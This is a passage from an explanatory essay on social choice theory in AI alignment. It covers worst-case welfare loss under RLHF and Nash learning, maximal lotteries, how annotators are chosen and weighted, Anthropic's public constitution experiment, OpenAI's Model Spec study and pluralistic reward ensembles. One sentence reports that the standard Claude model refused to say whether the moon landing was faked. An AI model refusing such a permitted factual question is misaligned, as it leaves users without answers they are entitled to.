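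This limits what any method can learn from comparisons. Suppose η is 10, 60% of people value the first response 0.2 more, and 40% value the second 0.6 more. People pick the first response 53% of the time, although the second is better on average by 0.12. They would also pick the first 53% of the time if everyone valued it about 0.012 more than the second. No method that uses only the percentages can distinguish these two populations.

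The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means people could end up with as little as a fifth of the average welfare they could have had. Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model directly on comparisons without scoring each response.

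| Method | Free to choose any response | Must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about η and order η² | at least exponential in η, sometimes unlimited |
| Nash learning | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about η/2 | about η/2 |

If η is 10, even the best method achieves only about a fifth of the possible welfare in the worst case, and RLHF achieves about a tenth or less. These theorems apply to a single prompt and a model that can produce any mixture of responses within the permitted distance. They concern the worst possible population and do not measure the loss in any real chatbot.

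### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning treats training as a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. Developers aim for a model that wins at least half the time against any opponent, and they can approach this goal by training the model against versions of itself. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, such a model follows a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin.

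In the example with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11, each proportional to the margin between the other two options. Against an opponent who always picks A, the lottery loses by 1 vote when it draws B and wins by 7 when it draws C, so its expected margin is (−7 + 7)/11 = 0. The expected margin is also zero against B and against C.

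Under a maximal lottery, adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the total probability of that answer, although adding a near-copy can. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so the five people choosing a colour always get blue. The lottery therefore doesn't help a minority when a question splits people 60 to 40, because the minority's answer never appears.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a fairer model would give the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. Ordinary RLHF can do this if developers optimise gently. In theory, training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. A 60–40 split produces a reward gap of 0.41. If the two answers start out equally likely, the majority's answer then appears 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when it is 5, and 98% when it is 10. Much of the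 harm to minorities may thus come from how strongly developers optimise for reward, and a different voting rule would not necessarily prevent it.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 ICML paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, traces the exponential losses in the table to a more specific cause, a mismatch between the responses that people compared and the responses that the model produced before RLHF. For a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, the distortion in a representative case is about ηB, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the model's output. If no response is more than a hundred times as common in one as in the other, B is about 4.6. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order η, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

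The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". This makes the welfare argument against ordinary RLHF much weaker for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's recent answers, though it remains a concern for those who reuse comparisons of text from other models. Wojtowicz and colleagues found limited welfare loss in four sets of real choices, which also suggests that the worst cases are unusual. Neither result rules out that particular people are left worse off even when the average is good.

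## Who should be asked, and should the answer be one model?

The voting rules compared so far assume the voters have already been chosen. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the voters as carefully as they choose the rule, starting from a "stakeholder population" of everyone the AI system will affect. This population can include people who never use the system, as well as small children and animals, who might need someone else to speak for them.

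### Choosing and weighting the people

Paid annotators are a poor match for such a population. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, reports that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because labour there was cheap. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on citizens' assemblies, whose organisers try to pick a small group that resembles the whole population. Alternatively, stakeholders could elect representatives under a proportional system, or each could give their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on. A campaign would find it harder to fill a random sample with its supporters, since nobody can volunteer for it, but elected representatives are accountable to the people who chose them.

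Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, works out how large a random sample has to be. For yes-or-no questions, the model's agreement with the sample will be within ε of its agreement with the whole population, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of sampled judgments is at least

(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

c is a constant, and V measures how flexible the model is, meaning how many different patterns of answers it could learn. The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so a sample of the whole world doesn't need to be larger than a sample of one country. Halving the error takes a little over four times as many judgments. V is enormous for a large language model, so the formula is little help in deciding how many people to hire. It also assumes that each judgment comes from a new random draw of a person and a question, but a typical annotator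 answers hundreds of questions.

Most democratic voting rules are anonymous, so swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether AI developers should keep this condition, since some evaluators have more experience and some merely copy others. There is a good case for dropping it on factual questions. If people make mistakes independently and person i is right with probability pᵢ, the most accurate rule gives that person's vote a weight of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first person can outvote five people like the second, but not six.

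No such calculation exists for values, because there is no agreed record of who has been right. A doctor knows more than most people about how patients die, but that doesn't obviously entitle the doctor to extra votes on whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying. A developer could weight votes by expertise on the factual parts of a question and count everyone equally on the rest. However, splitting a question into parts can change the outcome, as in the example of the safe and helpful output.

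### Principles as voters

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that in Constitutional AI, the written principles could be the voters. One response might rank first on honesty and another on kindness, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. They sketch a system in which people rank responses and justify each ranking by how well the responses satisfy principles from a fixed list. The system learns to rate responses on each principle separately, and then learns from the same people how to combine the ratings.

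This would make explicit the trade-offs that Constitutional AI leaves to the model. It also changes which conditions on a voting rule make sense. Unlike people, principles have no claim to equal treatment, so a developer could reasonably give "do not help anyone build a weapon" a veto and "be concise" very little weight. A principle that appears on the list several times in different words has several votes. The word "harmless" appears six times in the constitution that Anthropic was using for Claude in 2023.

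### Anthropic's public constitution

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let members of the public choose the principles, in a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never come across generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training on principles couldn't achieve, 275 statements remained.

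Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies together the estimated probability of agreement in each group:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group 1) × P(agree with s | group 2)

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group accept a statement, it has 87% support overall but scores only 0.67. If 86% of each group accept a second statement, it scores 0.74. The effective threshold was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included, although the first has slightly more supporters.

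A statement fails if fewer than 72.3% of either group agree with it, however popular it is in the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which understates the protection this gives each group. But the rule protects only the groups that the software finds. With two groups, a minority of one person in twenty can be placed in a larger group, where it is too small to block a statement.

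Huang and colleagues, rather than the voters, set the threshold for inclusion. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, and merged similar statements so that no idea would gain weight by repetition. About half the concepts in the finished document overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

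Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

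On political opinion questions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A model can therefore follow principles that people chose and still answer less like them. This counts as a success if representation means behaving as the public asked, but not if it means answering as the public would.

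The experiment shows that public input can produce a usable model, but not that the model behaves as the public asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. Participants also voted on each statement separately and never said which should take priority when two conflict. Most statements had broad agreement, perhaps because few people object to "be respectful" in the abstract. People are more likely to disagree about particular answers.

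### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) studies how well the company's Model Spec, its public rules for model behaviour, matches what people want. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by following the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

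Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which went to internal review. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician or party. It did not adopt two proposals with considerable support. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI considered this too open to mass manipulation. A large share also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had better safeguards.

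OpenAI names no voting rule, but its automated process aggregated participants' rankings by keeping the amendments that most improved agreement with them. If agreement means the share of pairs ranked the same way, the ideal result for each prompt is the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. Voting theorists call this method the Kemeny rule, and for the 23 voters in the earlier example it gives B, C, A. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they approved of the final amendments, and it left participants' disagreements to future research. Its study therefore concentrated on the preferences people shared, where the choice of rule matters least.

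Outside input remained advisory in 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final version. These staff draw on feedback forms, published criticism and exercises like the 2025 study, but the article mentions no formula for combining these views and no obligation to follow them. Anthropic likewise took outside advice on its 2026 constitution. Of these efforts, only the 2023 experiment used an explicit aggregation rule to choose the text.

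### Do the impossibility theorems rule out one model for everyone?

Mishra thinks that no voting procedure could make a single model suit everyone, and bases this on two theorems. From Arrow's theorem, Mishra concludes that there is no uniquely correct rule for combining annotators' preferences. The second theorem, which the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970, shows that no rule that works for every set of preferences can both respect unanimity and guarantee that at least two people each decide some private matter, such as the colour of their own walls.

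Mishra's example has two annotators and three possible outputs about a political party: "it is fascist", "it is not fascist" and "it's complicated". From best to worst, annotator A ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist, and annotator B ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. Suppose A is entitled to decide between "fascist" and "not fascist", and B between "not fascist" and "complicated". A's right rules out "not fascist", and B's rules out "complicated". Both annotators prefer "complicated" to "fascist", so unanimity rules out "fascist" too, which leaves no acceptable output.

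Mishra concludes that developers should build several models, each aligned with the preferences of a particular group, and publish the voting rule they use. Building several models has some merit even without the theorems, because any single set of defaults will overrule someone on a matter they consider their own business.

But both theorems only show that certain conditions cannot hold together, and theorists usually avoid Arrow's result by weakening its independence condition. Qiu proves a version of Arrow's theorem for decisions based on samples, and finds that the impossibility depends on a particular cyclic structure in the options. Sen's theorem relies on private rights, and it is hard to see why either annotator should have one over what a model tells everybody else. Where a matter is private, a developer could let each user decide it and ignore other people's preferences about it,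 even unanimous ones.

The impossibility theorems also apply to narrower groups. Arrow's theorem covers any group of two or more people with three or more options, and Sen's applies to as few as two people with private matters. A model for one town or one profession would face the same impossibility if its users could hold any preferences. Smaller groups help only if their members disagree less, or in a more orderly way. For instance, majority voting doesn't produce cycles if everyone's views lie along one left-to-right scale and each person prefers options closer to their own position. Researchers can check whether real groups fit this pattern.

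### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to aggregating preferences at all. A preference records which option someone picked but not why. Two annotators may both reject a joke, one because it is cruel and the other because it isn't funny, and a vote would count their judgments as the same. Some values may also be impossible to place on one scale, and a preference can be mistaken or malicious. They argue that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, much as we expect a doctor to follow medical ethics and not merely to please patients. They want the people affected to negotiate those standards.

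This is a serious problem for a reward model trained on comparisons alone, but less so for social choice theory, which also covers judgments about propositions. The system in which people justify their rankings by principles would keep some of their reasons. Negotiation also doesn't always end in agreement. If patients, doctors and insurers can't agree on how a medical assistant should behave, they will need a procedure for deciding, and voting theorists study the properties of such procedures.

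People may also care about the decision procedure for its own sake. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) points out that social choice usually starts from preferences over outcomes, which leaves out views about how decisions get made. If a company's staff wrote exactly the rules that a public vote would have produced, someone who wanted a vote could still reasonably object, and no ranking of chatbot responses would reveal that objection.

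### Several viewpoints in one system

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen and co-authors, appeared at the same 2024 conference as the position paper and argues that models should represent several viewpoints. It distinguishes a model that presents the range of reasonable answers, one that adopts a perspective on request, and one that gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. The position paper's ideas of electing a list of responses and of voting over probability distributions have similar aims, so the two programmes largely agree on this point.

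One way to build such a system is to train several reward models. Developers usually sort annotators into groups first, by demographics or by how they vote, and fit one reward model to each group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by four of the six people who wrote the survey by Halpern and colleagues, fits a small ensemble of reward models without grouping annotators. For every pair of responses, the share of the ensemble that scores the first higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer y to z, reward models with about 70% of the total weight should score y higher.

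The paper proves that a small ensemble of reward models can accurately represent how a population's preferences are split, and random sampling shows why. Suppose a developer picks k annotators at random and gives each a reward model that reproduces their ranking. For a pair on which a share p of the population prefers the first response, the expected squared error in the ensemble's estimate of p is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points, however many responses there are. In experiments, the paper's training method produced ensembles that matched annotators' disagreements more closely. A developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a reward model, or pick a reward model at random for each reply.

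Matching the percentage for every pair still doesn't reveal how the annotators rank the responses. Suppose half of them rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) face the same limit in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, where they aim for proportional answers. The model must give each response with a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where an α of 1 means exact proportionality. To apply this, they work out which shares the comparisons allow. If 40% of people prefer red to blue, for example, at most 40% can have red as their favourite. For the five people choosing a colour, this gives exactly 40% red, 60% blue and no green,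 whereas ordinary RLHF favours red and a maximal lottery favours blue.

Their method can also shift gradually from proportional answers towards the majority's favourite. This kind of proportionality counts only first choices, so it guarantees no share of the answers to a compromise that everyone ranks second. Proportionality is also a poor rule for dangerous requests. A chatbot shouldn't give instructions for making a bomb 3% of the time just because 3% of people want it to.

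### One system or several?

Conitzer and colleagues leave room for more than one model. They compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant, where it can make sense to split up if a minority would really dislike the majority's choice. Each country could train a model on its own citizens' feedback, or developers could collect everyone's feedback and then group people with similar views. A group that felt badly served could also pool its resources to build its own model.

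Conitzer and colleagues give three reasons for caution about using separate AI systems. Separate systems may divide people unnecessarily. Some institutions need a single system, and they suggest that two AI systems for the US federal government would amount to splitting the country in two. Unlike diners at separate restaurants, systems with different goals may also come into conflict when they interact. Conitzer and colleagues think it might be best to avoid competing AIs altogether, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely.

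Customising one model is a compromise between giving everyone the same model and building several. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has defaults that users or developers can override, and the company acknowledges that the defaults won't suit everyone. Users can settle many disagreements this way without a vote, such as those about tone or detail. But customisation doesn't resolve what a model should refuse to do to other people, because the people affected don't choose the settings. One set of limits has to cover everyone who shares the system, so some collective decision is still needed.

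Evidence could narrow parts of this dispute. Researchers could train models on national and on pooled feedback, then test which ones people in each country prefer and whether the national models make people less willing to hear opposing views. They could run simulated negotiations between AI systems with different values and count how often the negotiations break down. They could also ask people whether they accept an unwelcome rule more readily after a vote. But these experiments wouldn't settle whether a 5% minority deserves 5% of the answers, a model of its own, or only an equal vote. They also wouldn't settle which matters are private enough that the majority should have no say.
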